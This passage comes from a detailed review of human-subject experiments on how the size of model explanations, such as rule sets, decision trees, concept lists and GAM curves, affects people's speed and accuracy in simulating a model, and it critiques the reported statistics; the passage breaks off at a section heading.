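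The intermediate concept, parent, makes some definitions much shorter. Defining great-grandparent using only mother and father takes eight rules, one for each sequence of mothers and fathers over three generations. Adding parent reduces this to three rules, one defining a great-grandparent as a parent's parent's parent and two defining mothers and fathers as parents. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) print both versions in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a longer account of the same experiment, and measure their size in symbols, counting every relation name and variable. The concept cuts great-grandparent from 96 symbols to 24, but it lengthens grandfather from 18 to 21 because that definition uses the concept only once.

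The concept did not help in general. Schmid and colleagues found the clearest sign of a benefit for great-grandparent, where it saved the most text. Students given the concept there answered about 1.6 more of the seven questions correctly, but only if they had meaningless labels and answered the questions before trying to name the relation, and even that result was weak (*p* = 0.09). The familiar words "mother" and "father" had a somewhat clearer effect, with students answering about 1.6 more questions correctly for grandfather (*p* = 0.03).

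The evidence about speed is less direct than Lage and colleagues' summary implies. Schmid and colleagues report that students who correctly worked out what a relation meant answered faster. These students also scored higher on all four problems, averaging 5.8 correct answers for ancestor, against 3.1 for those who gave a wrong meaning. Recognising a relation may well save time, because someone who knows that *p* means "grandparent" can read the answer off the family tree without using the rules. But abler students would probably be better at both naming the relation and answering the questions. Schmid and colleagues do not report that adding the intermediate concept made anyone faster.

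The experiment also did not test a concept with a meaningful name. The parent concept was always named *p1*, even in the versions with "mother" and "father", so students had to recognise it themselves. Some people evidently find such names useful. In a pilot with 16 programmers who were more experienced than the students, about a third made notes on their question sheets, and some of the notes showed that they had named the relations before answering, without being asked. A direct test would compare people's speed and accuracy on the same rules written with "parent", with *p1*, or with mothers and fathers spelled out each time.

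### Why accuracy hardly changed

In the 2019 experiments, none of the changes in size had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues attribute this to the instruction to put accuracy before speed. In their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower when participants had to answer quickly or within a time limit, because they guessed at the last moment rather than give no answer. A harder explanation might therefore have caused more errors if participants had been in a hurry.

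The selection of participants probably hid some errors too. The analysis includes only people who answered all three questions correctly in one of two practice rounds, which excluded more than half of the recruits. Lage and colleagues designed the tasks with expert users in mind and think this made them hard for laypeople. Someone who could manage two rules but not ten may well have failed both practice rounds. The response times also leave out every wrong answer, so they exclude the time people spent on long explanations they failed to follow.

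The experiments also tested only a small range of sizes. Ten lines fit on one screen, and a participant can read them all in a few minutes. These experiments provide no evidence that accuracy would be as high with a hundred lines.

However, accuracy could fall when a question was hard enough. In the length experiments, people had much lower odds of answering counterfactual questions correctly than simulation questions. The estimates imply that if people got 90% of simulation questions right, they would get 62% to 69% of counterfactual questions right.

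Going from two output terms to five reduced the estimated odds of a correct answer by about a third for medicine and 30% for recipes. For someone who starts at 90% accuracy, either change means a fall to about 86%. Neither effect was significant after the correction (*p* = 0.011 and 0.077), but the estimates are similar in both settings, and a small loss of accuracy seems more likely than none.

Estimated accuracy rose very slightly with the number of lines, rather than falling. Rough 95% intervals still allow for a fall from 90% to about 89% for medicine, or to about 85% for recipes, as the set grows from two lines to ten. Length could therefore have had a small effect on these participants' accuracy, but a large one is unlikely.

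That conflicts with the 2018 results, where longer explanations reduced accuracy. Narayanan and colleagues report coefficients of −0.017 per line for medicine and −0.012 for recipes, of which only the first is significant after correction. These figures make sense only as changes in the proportion of correct answers, although they describe the method as logistic regression, which would make the effects tiny. A logistic regression on 73 people with 12 answers each could not have a standard error below about 0.02, so a coefficient of −0.017 could not have reached their *p*-value of 0.0001. If the coefficients are changes in proportion, going from two lines to ten lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points for medicine and 9 for recipes.

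The longer sets seem to have been easier for the 2019 participants than for the 2018 participants, in both time and errors. Each extra line added only about a third as much time in 2019 as in 2018, so taking more time and care doesn't seem to explain the difference in errors.

One likely reason is that the participants differed. Narayanan and colleagues kept three-quarters of their recruits, whereas Lage and colleagues kept two-fifths, after a practice round that included the harder counterfactual questions. The rules also differed. Lage and colleagues wrote only one decision set for each combination of sizes and changed the words in it for each task. If one of the ten-line sets was unusually easy, the results would seem to show that length had no effect.

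A quirk of this kind might also explain a strange result from 2018, when accuracy in the medicine setting rose by about 4 percentage points with each extra chunk, a significant increase. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the harder explanations may have made people think more carefully, an idea they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In 2019, however, the effect of chunks on accuracy was close to zero in both settings.

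A more recent experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues has some of the same limits. Besides the linear models described earlier, they tested decision-tree rules with a depth of 2 or 3. Depth had no significant effect on simulation accuracy either. But the deeper trees added only one question, and the researchers excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly as many as the 340 they kept. They still suspect that size contributed to one result. With the rules on the screen, people correctly predicted the network's output for 79% of mushrooms and 75% of wines, and the mushroom tree had two fewer endings. The researchers also point out that the mushroom data contained more of the abrupt, non-linear patterns that rules capture well, so the smaller tree may not have been the reason.

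## Tree depth and the number of calculation steps

Trees with depths of two and three are too similar to reveal much about the effect of depth. Other researchers have compared paths of one question with paths of seven, and tested trees alongside regressions and small neural networks. People take longer to simulate a model when an input requires more steps, but they make more mistakes only in some experiments. Steps range from checking a yes-or-no feature to multiplying with decimals.

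### Counting the steps for one input

Slack and colleagues illustrate their operation count with a tree that uses two numbers, *a* and *b*. The input *a* = −80, *b* = 200 takes five questions and 17 operations to reach an ending, while *a* = −64, *b* = 115 takes ten questions and 32 operations.

Each question costs three operations: fetching the value of a feature, checking whether the path ends here, and comparing the value with a threshold. The ending itself adds a fetch and a check. A path of *d* questions therefore costs 3*d* + 2 operations:

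- five questions: (3 × 5) + 2 = 17
- ten questions: (3 × 10) + 2 = 32

For a tree, then, the operation count is the length of the path in different units.

The researchers got their counts by rewriting the prediction procedures of a standard machine-learning library to log every operation the computer performed. A person's work is somewhat different, because one of the three operations, checking whether a box in the diagram is an ending, takes a reader only a glance and almost no effort.

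The count is harder to interpret for models that do arithmetic. A *logistic regression* adds up weighted features as a linear model does, converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if the result is at least 0.5. It may require multiplying −218 by 0.2, which takes much more effort than checking whether −80 is below a threshold, but each counts as one operation. The count also includes operations that people could skip. The final conversion uses an exponent, which the instructions suggested typing into a search engine. But the result is at least 0.5 exactly when the sum is at least zero, so participants who knew this could have answered by checking whether the sum was negative.

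### Trees, regressions and small neural networks

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them $3.50 each. They analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had tried their best to answer correctly. Each person simulated a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order.

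Slack and colleagues generated artificial data with two, three or five features, so participants couldn't rely on outside knowledge. They dropped a planned ten-feature version because people took too long in pilot studies. For the regression and the network, participants worked through the arithmetic on a form, with one page for each layer of the network. Even the paper's example network, which has only two features, requires 18 multiplications.

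After each simulation, participants saw the same input with one feature slightly changed, such as *a* = −89 instead of −85, and had to give the new output. They could see their earlier calculations but had no boxes for redoing them. Slack and colleagues compare this task to a defence lawyer trying to find out whether a small change in a client's record would alter a computer-generated risk score.

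| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Half of all guesses are right, so these scores overstate how many people worked out the answer. If every participant either worked it out or tossed a coin, an accuracy of 77% would mean that 54% had worked out the tree's answer. The same calculation gives 27% for the regression and 20% for the network. The assumption is crude, but the results suggest that most people failed to follow a regression with five features or fewer, even with a form to guide them.

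The trees had a clear advantage over the regression and the network. Those two were closer together, and on the original inputs Slack and colleagues found no significant difference between them after correcting for the number of tests. They suggest that the two forms may have been too similar.

Changing the input made no difference to accuracy on trees, probably because people could follow the diagram again, but it made the network much harder. Accuracy on the network was 54%, which was not significantly better than guessing after the same correction. Some of those errors must have carried over from the first question, but even among the 556 people who had just simulated the network correctly, only 61% were right about the changed input, compared with 72% for the regression and 83% for the tree. People can apparently get through a long calculation without learning how its result depends on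 the input.

### Whether more steps cause more mistakes

Before the study, Slack and colleagues registered their predictions that people would take longer and become less accurate as the operation count rose. Response times did rise with the count, which is unsurprising when a form makes people carry out the operations one by one. Simulating a network sometimes took more than 30 minutes. The researchers suspect that participants kept going because they feared losing their payment, so people with less time or no such incentive might give up.

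The evidence about accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Slack and colleagues present the fall in accuracy as a general result in the abstract, but in the results section they describe a clear trend only for decision trees. The only evidence they give for that trend is a scatter plot, with no correlation or statistical test. The trees had 30 different inputs, so each point averages the answers of about 31 people and could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

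The researchers found no clear trend among regressions or among networks, but the study had little chance of detecting one. In these models every input requires the same operations, so the number of steps changes only with the number of features. With four datasets, each type of model could have at most four different step counts, and probably had three, because two of the datasets had two features each. The researchers also suspect that some people never understood the forms, which would hide any effect of size on those who did.

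Comparing the types with each other doesn't solve the problem, because every network had a higher count than every regression. The networks' lower scores could be due to the number of steps or to something else about networks. Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people might struggle with models of more than 100 operations, since participants consistently failed on the largest networks. But no tree or regression in the study was that large, so the cause could be the networks themselves, as Slack and colleagues acknowledge. By the formula above, a tree would need a path of 33 questions to exceed 100 operations, and the study doesn't show whether people could manage that many easy comparisons.

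The trend among trees is also confounded, because inputs with long paths probably came from larger, more crowded trees. A tree tests one feature at a time, so it needs many questions to approximate a slanted boundary between "yes" and "no". Three of the four datasets were rotated, which produces such boundaries, and the researchers set no limit on depth. People may have made mistakes because they had more steps to take, or because they had more boxes to search.

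### The path and the whole tree

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) separated path length from tree size. The 69 participants were data-mining researchers, computing students and other IT specialists. They classified animals as mammals, reptiles, insects and so on by following trees that tested features such as hair or number of legs. The trees had from 3 to 11 endings and from two to four branches at each question, and the paths were one to seven questions long. Everyone answered all 30 simulation questions, so the researchers could compare each person's times on different paths.

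In 18 comparisons, the path became one step longer while the number of endings and branches stayed the same. Response time rose significantly in 13 of them, and people rated the longer path as harder in 16. Having more endings also slowed people down, but less consistently, and not when the answer was close to the top of the tree. These results fit the idea that people mostly ignore the branches of a tree they don't need, as they seem to skip most of the rules in a decision set.

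In Piltaver and colleagues' study, accuracy was 97.6% and did not depend on the length of the path. It may have been higher than the 77% in Slack and colleagues' study partly because most of the features had yes-or-no answers, whereas Slack and colleagues' participants had to compare numbers with thresholds, some of them negative. Piltaver and colleagues' participants also had more training. The data-mining experts got 99% right, and the students were about three times as likely to make a mistake.

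Knowledge of animals probably helped too. A person who reads that an animal gives milk can answer "mammal" without looking at the tree. Piltaver and colleagues chose a subject that everyone knew so that nobody would have an unfair advantage, but this means the test measures simulation less purely than one with artificial data would. Prior knowledge could also account for some of the extra time on long paths, if the animals at the end of them were harder to recognise.

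Longer paths may lead to more errors when the task is harder. In one task, participants had to say which features would need to change for an animal to be put in another class. The experts answered 96% of these questions correctly and the students 83%. Accuracy in this and the other harder tasks tended to fall as paths got longer, though these declines were not statistically significant.

An earlier experiment did find that size reduced accuracy. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. According to a summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence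 when the models were larger.

The participants in that experiment were business students who had never used any of the formats. Besides classifying cases, they had to check statements against a model and judge whether two models were equivalent. They found these logical questions considerably harder than classification, so the questions may account for much of the loss of accuracy. Together with the other two studies, the result suggests that extra steps mainly slow readers down when they are experienced and each step is easy, but also make them less accurate when they are inexperienced or the steps are hard.

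Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats. A decision table lists combinations of conditions in a grid, and in the kind they tested, each input matches exactly one combination. The reader can look for that match instead of working through a chain of questions. The number of conditions in a model is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless the format stays the same.

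A tree can also be made shallower by giving each question more branches. A tree with nine endings needs only two levels if every question has three answers, but at least four if every question has two. Piltaver and colleagues found that more branches per question slowed people down, except when the question was trivial. When they showed participants a two-way and a three-way tree side by side, each with nine endings, 42% saw little or no difference. The rest were evenly split between preferring the deeper tree and preferring the one with more branches.

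Path length had the strongest effect on the time people needed for one input, but the number of endings best predicted how hard the whole tree looked to them. When 52 of the participants rated how easy each of 11 trees was to comprehend, the average ratings correlated more strongly with the number of endings (0.97) than with tree depth (0.57). This is good evidence for Lipton's suggestion that simulatability has two subtypes, though 11 trees is a small sample and none had more than 11 endings.

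Presentation affected participants' opinions at least as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average preference was 1.92 for a tree with four endings over one with ten, and 2.31 for a coloured diagram over a plain-text version of the same tree. Familiarity may have inflated the second figure, because participants had used the coloured style throughout the survey.

Piltaver and colleagues propose measuring a tree by the depths of its endings, weighted by how much each ending matters:

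*c*₁ = Σ *w*ₗ*d*ₗ

Here *d*ₗ is the depth of ending *l* and *w*ₗ is its weight. If the weights are the shares of inputs that reach each ending, *c*₁ is the average number of questions a reader must answer. Take the two loan trees from earlier, and suppose that 60% of applicants have missed a payment, 20% have not and are free of debt, and 20% have not but are in debt. Tree A always takes two questions. Tree B takes

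(0.6 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.6 questions.

With these weights Tree B scores lower, but with equal weights Tree A does, because its depths add up to 8 and Tree B's add up to 9. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases near the top, which shortens the typical path without removing anything from the tree. With equal weights, *c*₁ predicted the ratings less well than a count of the endings did (0.74 against 0.97), perhaps because people were judging the whole tree without a particular input in mind.

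### Choosing a tree by timing its readers

A designer who wants a tree that is easy to simulate now has several sizes to choose from, and they can favour different trees. Several of the researchers behind the alien experiments tried selecting trees by people's actual response times. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, gave each model *M* a score for each input *x*:

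score(*x*, *M*) = time cap − mean response time

If the mean response time exceeds the cap, the score is zero. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that people simulate in 20 seconds on average scores 40, and one that takes them 35 seconds scores 25. The whole model's score is the average over a sample of inputs. The formula ignores wrong answers, so a tree that people simulated quickly but incorrectly would still score well. That was probably a minor problem here, since accuracy stayed above 85%.

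The researchers trained 500 trees on each of two datasets, one about whether mushrooms are poisonous and one about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They looked for the tree with the best score among those that predicted accurately enough. Testing all of these on people would have been too expensive, so they tested one tree, used a statistical model to estimate the scores of similar trees, and then tested another that looked promising or that they knew little about. They repeated this for ten rounds, with eight questions about each tree.

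They also recorded four measures of size that the search did not use: the number of nodes, the number of features in the whole tree, the average path length, and the average number of different features on a path. In computer simulations, the best tree by one measure could rank far down by another. With human readers, the search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths on the mushroom data, and at one with the fewest features on the income data. Lage and colleagues conclude that the best proxy for human response time differs between datasets.

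The screen design may explain part of the income result. Participants saw only the features that the tree used, so a tree with fewer features also gave them a shorter list to search. If the list had always shown all thirteen features, a tree that used fewer of them might have helped less.

The evidence for different winners is also weak. Nine machine-learning students and researchers read the mushroom trees and seven read the income trees, and none of the differences in their response times was statistically significant. The researchers ran the search with people only once on each dataset, so another group might have led it to a different tree. The same people read every tree, so practice could also have made the later ones seem easier. To check for this, Lage and colleagues had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person became only about two seconds faster, which is weak evidence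 against practice as an explanation because only one person was tested.

Lage and colleagues had first hoped to use workers on Mechanical Turk, with different people reading each tree. In a pilot, 33 people took an average of 31.6 seconds per question on a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 people took 30.9 seconds on one with long paths. This doesn't contradict the finding that longer paths take more time, because people differ so much in speed that the comparison could have missed a difference of several seconds. Piltaver and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each person's own times. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search with groups this large would cost about $1,000.

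Researchers more often use simulation tests to check a single model they have already chosen, which provides no evidence about the effect of size. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained neural networks to play video games and fitted simpler models to imitate their moves. They then gave 50 people the same decision tree, fitted for the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, and asked which move it would choose in each of four situations. They recorded answers, response times and ratings of trust, and reported them in charts without stating an overall accuracy or average time.

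It is also unclear which tree the participants followed. In Qian and colleagues' worked example, the tree checks features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. They state that the four test questions are based on the same tree, but those questions list only features 2, 4 and 12, with values as high as 24,553. They also cut the printed tree to a depth of three to make it legible, but their figures for how well the tree plays come from the full version. If participants used the printed tree, their answers show how well people can simulate a shortened tree, and the full one may be much harder to follow.

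## How many concepts people can use in explanations of image classifiers

Participants in the tree experiments could read each feature's value off the screen. Someone simulating an image classifier may first have to find the values in a photograph, for example by checking whether it contains a lamp or a flag. In that case, a longer explanation requires more searching as well as more calculation. In the main experiment on this, people with longer lists of concepts were slower and overlooked more of them, but the concepts they noticed pointed to the model's output about as often as with shorter lists. The researchers recommended a limit of 32 concepts, which later papers have adopted, although no participant tried to use more than 32.

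### Scoring a photograph

An image classifier sorts photographs into classes, such as "bedroom" or "street". A *concept* is something visible that people can name, such as a bed or the sky. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that score each class by adding a constant and a coefficient for every concept present in the photo. The class with the highest score is the explanation's prediction of the model's output.

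They introduced participants to the idea with this score for "golf course", in which each concept counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

3.71 + 2.61 grass + 1.85 sky + 1.03 person − 1.94 building − 1.75 wall − 0.87 road

A photo of grass and sky scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17. A photo with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78, but it scores 5.83 for "street", so the explanation predicts "street".

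These sums are simplified explanations of a neural network, which doesn't use them itself. The researchers fitted the coefficients to reproduce the network's outputs from lists of what human annotators had found in each photo. A penalty on the coefficients controlled how many concepts stayed in the sum. Without a strict penalty, the sums can get long. One explanation of "bedroom" has 37 concepts, with coefficients ranging from +4.2 for bed to −0.1 for flower. Earlier methods drew on vocabularies of 112, 660 or 1,197 concepts.

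### Testing 8, 16 and 32 concepts

The network could recognise 365 kinds of scene, but Ramaswamy and colleagues gave participants only four candidate classes for each photo, labelled A to D, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw either explanations that used 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or ten example photos for each class with no concepts.

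Participants in the concept groups ticked every listed concept that they could see in the photo. The computer updated the four scores as they ticked, and they then chose a class. A larger explanation therefore gave them more concepts to look for and a longer display, but none of the arithmetic that made the eight-feature apartment model so hard.

| Explanation | Median time per photo | Concept recall | Accuracy at predicting the output |
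|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

*Concept recall* is the share of the concepts present in a photo that the participant ticked. Each extra concept added about 1.2 seconds. The rate was nearly the same from 8 to 16 concepts as from 16 to 32, so there is no sign of a size at which people suddenly slowed down. An extra line in the 2019 alien experiments also added about a second.

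Recall fell by 15 percentage points as the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues report standard deviations of 25 to 29 points but no significance tests. If those figures describe the spread between participants, a rough 95% interval for the fall runs from 2 to 28 points. Recall probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain, and the difference between 16 and 32 concepts could easily be due to chance.

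The longer lists may also have contained harder concepts. One list of 32 includes both "stairs" and "stairway", both "pot" and "flowerpot", and terms like "ashcan" and "trade name". A participant could see an object clearly and still tick a different box from the annotators. A cleaner test would compare recall for the same eight concepts shown alone and among 24 others.

Participants given 32 concepts saw five photos each instead of ten, because the full set had made the study "too long and overwhelming". This probably made the longest lists look easier than they were. To make up for the fewer photos per person, the researchers recruited 50 people for that group and 25 for each of the others.

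### Why accuracy stayed flat when recall fell

Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy for the concept groups from the concepts each participant ticked, rather than from the participant's own choice of class. They worked out which class had the highest score given those ticks and counted it as the prediction. The figures therefore show the simulation accuracy of someone who always follows the scores. Actual participants could have done worse by misreading the screen, or better by overruling a score that looked wrong.

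The effect of overlooking a concept depends on the concept. The practice photo in the instructions contained a wall, a floor and a person. The table shows the four scores, calculated from the published coefficients, for someone who ticks all three and for someone who misses one.

| Concepts ticked | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, floor, person | **6.44** | 2.85 | 4.22 | −2.09 |
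| Wall, floor | **5.19** | 2.85 | 2.85 | −3.47 |
| Wall, person | 4.81 | 2.85 | **6.46** | −0.43 |

Recall is 67% in both lower rows. Missing the person changes three scores, but Scene 1 still scores highest, whereas missing the floor makes Scene 3 score highest. The floor matters so much because it raises the score of one leading class and lowers the score of the other.

Many concepts in a long list matter very little. In one 32-concept explanation, a skyscraper changes the score of Scene D by 2.73 and a mountain changes it by 0.07. Overlooking several concepts like the mountain can greatly reduce a person's recall while hardly affecting the predicted class. Extra concepts may also provide more evidence for the right class, so that it still scores highest despite more mistakes. The published averages don't show how much each of these two effects contributed.

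Accuracy may also look flat partly because it was measured imprecisely. Under the same assumption about the standard deviations, the true change from 8 to 32 concepts could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 10. A collapse in accuracy is therefore unlikely, but a moderate loss is still plausible.

The choice of photos matters more for how to use the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photos for which the explanation, applied to the annotators' labels, gave the same class as the model. Anyone who ticked exactly the right concepts would therefore have scored 100%, so every error in the concept groups came from wrong or missing ticks. Dropping concepts normally makes an explanation disagree with the model more often, but on these photos even the short explanations always agreed with it. On an ordinary mixture of photos, people might predict the model's output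 better with 32 concepts than with 8.

The researchers concluded that concepts had little or no advantage over example photos. The times support this, because people with 32 concepts took four times as long as people with examples. The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence, because the concept group's scores were calculated from their ticks, while the example group had nothing to tick and must have been scored on their own answers. People with examples could also recognise a kitchen and match it to the other kitchens, while people with concepts saw only letters and coefficients. The examples may have worked partly because both the model and the participants can recognise kitchens.

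### Where the limit of 32 comes from

In their abstract, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 concepts as an upper bound, beyond which explanations are much less useful in practice. Their simulation task can't establish that, because no group had more than 32 concepts. Accuracy also didn't fall as the number of concepts rose to 32. If the time per concept stayed the same, a 64-concept explanation would take nearly a minute and a half per photo, which is tedious but feasible.

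The bound really rests on the growing effort and on a question about preferences. After the photo task, participants saw a chart of the trade-off between simplicity, meaning the number of concepts, and correctness, which is another name for fidelity. Correctness rose with the number of concepts. Participants then chose the size they would prefer:

| Up to 4 concepts | Up to 8 | Up to 16 | Up to 32 | Up to 64 |
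|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 28% | 33% | 21% | 6% |

The figure for 4 concepts is what remains after subtracting the published figures from the total. Very few people wanted 64 concepts, but 73% chose 16 or fewer, so these answers support a limit of 16 nearly as well as a limit of 32.

Participants' choices also depend on the chart they see. One participant chose 16 concepts because the gain in correctness beyond that point looked small. If the explanations had needed 64 concepts to be right most of the time, the same person might have chosen 64. Another picked 32 because it was "the most correct", although 64 was also an option and the chart showed that larger explanations were more correct. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that developers debugging a model may accept more complexity than laypeople. So 32 is a reasonable default for a general audience, but a poor estimate of how many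 concepts people can use.

### How later research has used the limit

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed *UFO*, a method for generating concept explanations. They allowed up to 16 concepts for a model that distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes and up to 32 for models with more classes. To justify these limits, they cited their earlier study as evidence that people can realistically reason with only about that many.

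Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, describe the finding more accurately, as a preference for seeing 32 concepts or fewer. They tested *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict which concepts are present and then use only those predictions to choose a class. Twelve people with dermatology expertise used one to diagnose skin conditions, and 104 laypeople used others to play blackjack. The researchers put the concepts in a scrollable list so that participants would see fewer at first, but the dermatology model had only 22 concepts, already fewer than 32. Scrolling also hides part of the explanation without shortening it. Every participant who saw concepts had the same kind of list, so the study doesn't show whether scrolling helped.

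A limit on the number of concepts also has to specify which concepts count. In the 2022 experiment, people had to check all 32 concepts, including the absent ones. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead count the concepts that contribute to a single decision. They aim for about five, though the model can recognise many more. *ConSim* tested vocabularies of 3 to 500 concepts, using language models in place of human participants. The best size was often very large, which the researchers attributed to showing only the most important concepts.

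Someone reading a short list of the concepts a model detected has a much easier task than Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants, who had to search the photo for concepts themselves. A vocabulary of 500 concepts may be no harder to use than one of 30 if the screen shows five either way. But the reader has to rely on the model to have recognised those five correctly.

In the most relevant recent human study, *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) showed 50 people 30 images each, with up to 70 concepts that a bird classifier had used for each image. Participants rated how likely the model was to have classified the bird correctly, and the researchers used the average rating for each of eight models as a measure of trust. Trust was closely correlated with *precision*, the share of displayed concepts that were actually present (*r* = 0.94). Its correlation with *sparsity*, the share of concepts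 left out of the explanation, was weaker and not statistically significant (*r* = 0.63, *p* = 0.09).

With only eight models, a correlation of 0.63 could reflect anything from no relationship to a very strong one, so the study is poor evidence that length doesn't matter. Sparsity and precision also tended to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study also tested trust rather than simulation, since participants judged whether the model was right and did not have to predict which bird it would name.

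The same paper shows that longer lists can contain a larger share of wrong concepts, which might put people off even if they don't mind reading. In one set of bird classifiers, Panousis and Marcos kept only the highest-scoring concepts for each image. Raising the cap from 32 concepts to 64 increased the model's accuracy from 61% to 71%, but lowered precision, the share of listed concepts that were correct, from 55% to 38%.

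Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) observe in *CBM-Bench* that evaluations of concept bottleneck models often ignore the size of the concept set. Testing the limit on how many concepts people can use would require having them simulate a classifier with more than 32 concepts while keeping the quality of the concepts the same. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

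## Estimating the cognitive load of graphs and reducing it

People took about the same time to check each concept on a list, so the length of the list was a fair guide to the work. Curves vary much more, because one may be almost straight and another may have a dozen bends. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to estimate the cognitive load of a set of graphs, and an algorithm for finding sets with a lower load. People read and remembered the lower-load explanations more easily than a full set of curves, but were worse at using them to work out how a change in one feature would change the prediction.

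### One curve for each feature

A *generalized additive model*, or GAM, makes a prediction by adding up one curve for each feature:

prediction = constant + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Suppose a model of house prices starts from a constant of $300,000. To simulate it for a 60-year-old house of 120 square metres, a reader finds 120 on the floor-area curve, where the height is +$90,000, and 60 on the age curve, where the height is −$20,000. The prediction is $300,000 + $90,000 − $20,000 = $370,000. The reader has to read each curve accurately but doesn't have to multiply.

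A linear model is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line, so one number, the slope, describes each curve. In another GAM, the curve for a house's age might fall for 40 years, rise for the next 30 as houses start to count as period homes, and then fall again. Counting features gives both models the same size, although the wavy curve takes longer to describe and is probably harder to remember.

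### Combining curves and bars in one estimate

Abdul and colleagues estimate a curve's cognitive load by counting its *visual chunks*, the stretches into which its turning points divide it. A curve with *n* turning points has *n* + 1 chunks, so the wavy age curve, which turns twice, has three. They took the idea from earlier research in which people took longer to read graphs with more reversals of trend.

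A straight-line relationship can appear as a line in a graph of its own, or as one bar in a shared chart that shows the slopes of several features. The estimated load of the whole display is a weighted sum:

load = (chunks in curves) + *α* × (straight-line graphs) + *β* × (bars)

Features that the display leaves out add nothing.

To set the weights, the researchers timed 305 people on Mechanical Turk as each studied one of 27 explanations of Boston house prices. The explanations had 4, 8 or 12 features, and none, some or all of the features had curves. Participants knew that the explanation would disappear before the questions, so the times measure how long they took to memorise it, which may differ from how long they would need to simulate the model.

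According to the researchers' regression, each chunk in a curve raised the logarithm of reading time by 0.039, each straight-line graph by 0.071 and each bar by 0.048. Dividing by the figure for a chunk gives an *α* of about 1.8 and a *β* of about 1.2. Abdul and colleagues report almost the same *α*, 1.83, but a *β* of 0.686, which is roughly the figure for a bar divided by the figure for a straight-line graph. They seem to have used the wrong divisor, and the difference is large enough to change a comparison between one curve and several bars:

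| Display | Load with *β* = 0.686 | Load with *β* = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| One curve with three turning points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Three bars | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Six bars | 4.1 | 7.4 |

With the published weight, the curve is as demanding as six bars, but with the recalculated weight it is only slightly more demanding than three. With either weight, a bar is less demanding than a straight line in its own graph, which supports the decision to show straight-line relationships as bars.

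The calibration shows that people spend longer on graphs with more curves, but it doesn't show that bends add to the load. The regression originally had separate terms for the number of curves and the number of chunks. Each extra curve raised the logarithm of reading time by 0.385, but each extra chunk lowered it by 0.073. This probably doesn't mean that people read wavier curves faster. The regression could hardly separate the two effects, because the number of chunks was nearly proportional to the number of curves, at about 3.4 chunks per curve. The researchers used that ratio to merge the two terms into a single weight per chunk.

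### Smoothing, straightening and removing curves

The usual way of fitting a GAM already discourages bends. It looks for the curves that minimise

squared prediction error + *λ* × wiggliness

where wiggliness measures how much the slopes change along the curves. A higher *λ* produces smoother curves, usually at some cost in accuracy.

The COGAM algorithm can also replace a curve with a straight line or remove the feature. With 12 features, each of which can be curved, straight or absent, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible combinations. The algorithm avoids most of them by ranking the features. It first removes those that are least informative about the price, and among the rest it first straightens those that a straight line fits well. This leaves 91 combinations.

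The algorithm refits the model for each combination it tries. The remaining curves can develop extra bends to make up for the lost features, so the algorithm gradually raises the minimum *λ*. This produces a range of models, each with an estimated load and an accuracy measured on held-out data. The designer can then choose a low-load model with acceptable accuracy.

How much accuracy is lost by simplifying a display depends on the data. On two of the four datasets that Abdul and colleagues tried, some models roughly matched both the accuracy of a full GAM and the low estimated load of a sparse linear model. On a third, reducing the load also reduced accuracy. On the fourth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the full GAM, which suggests that many of the relationships were close to straight lines.

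### Easier to remember but harder to use

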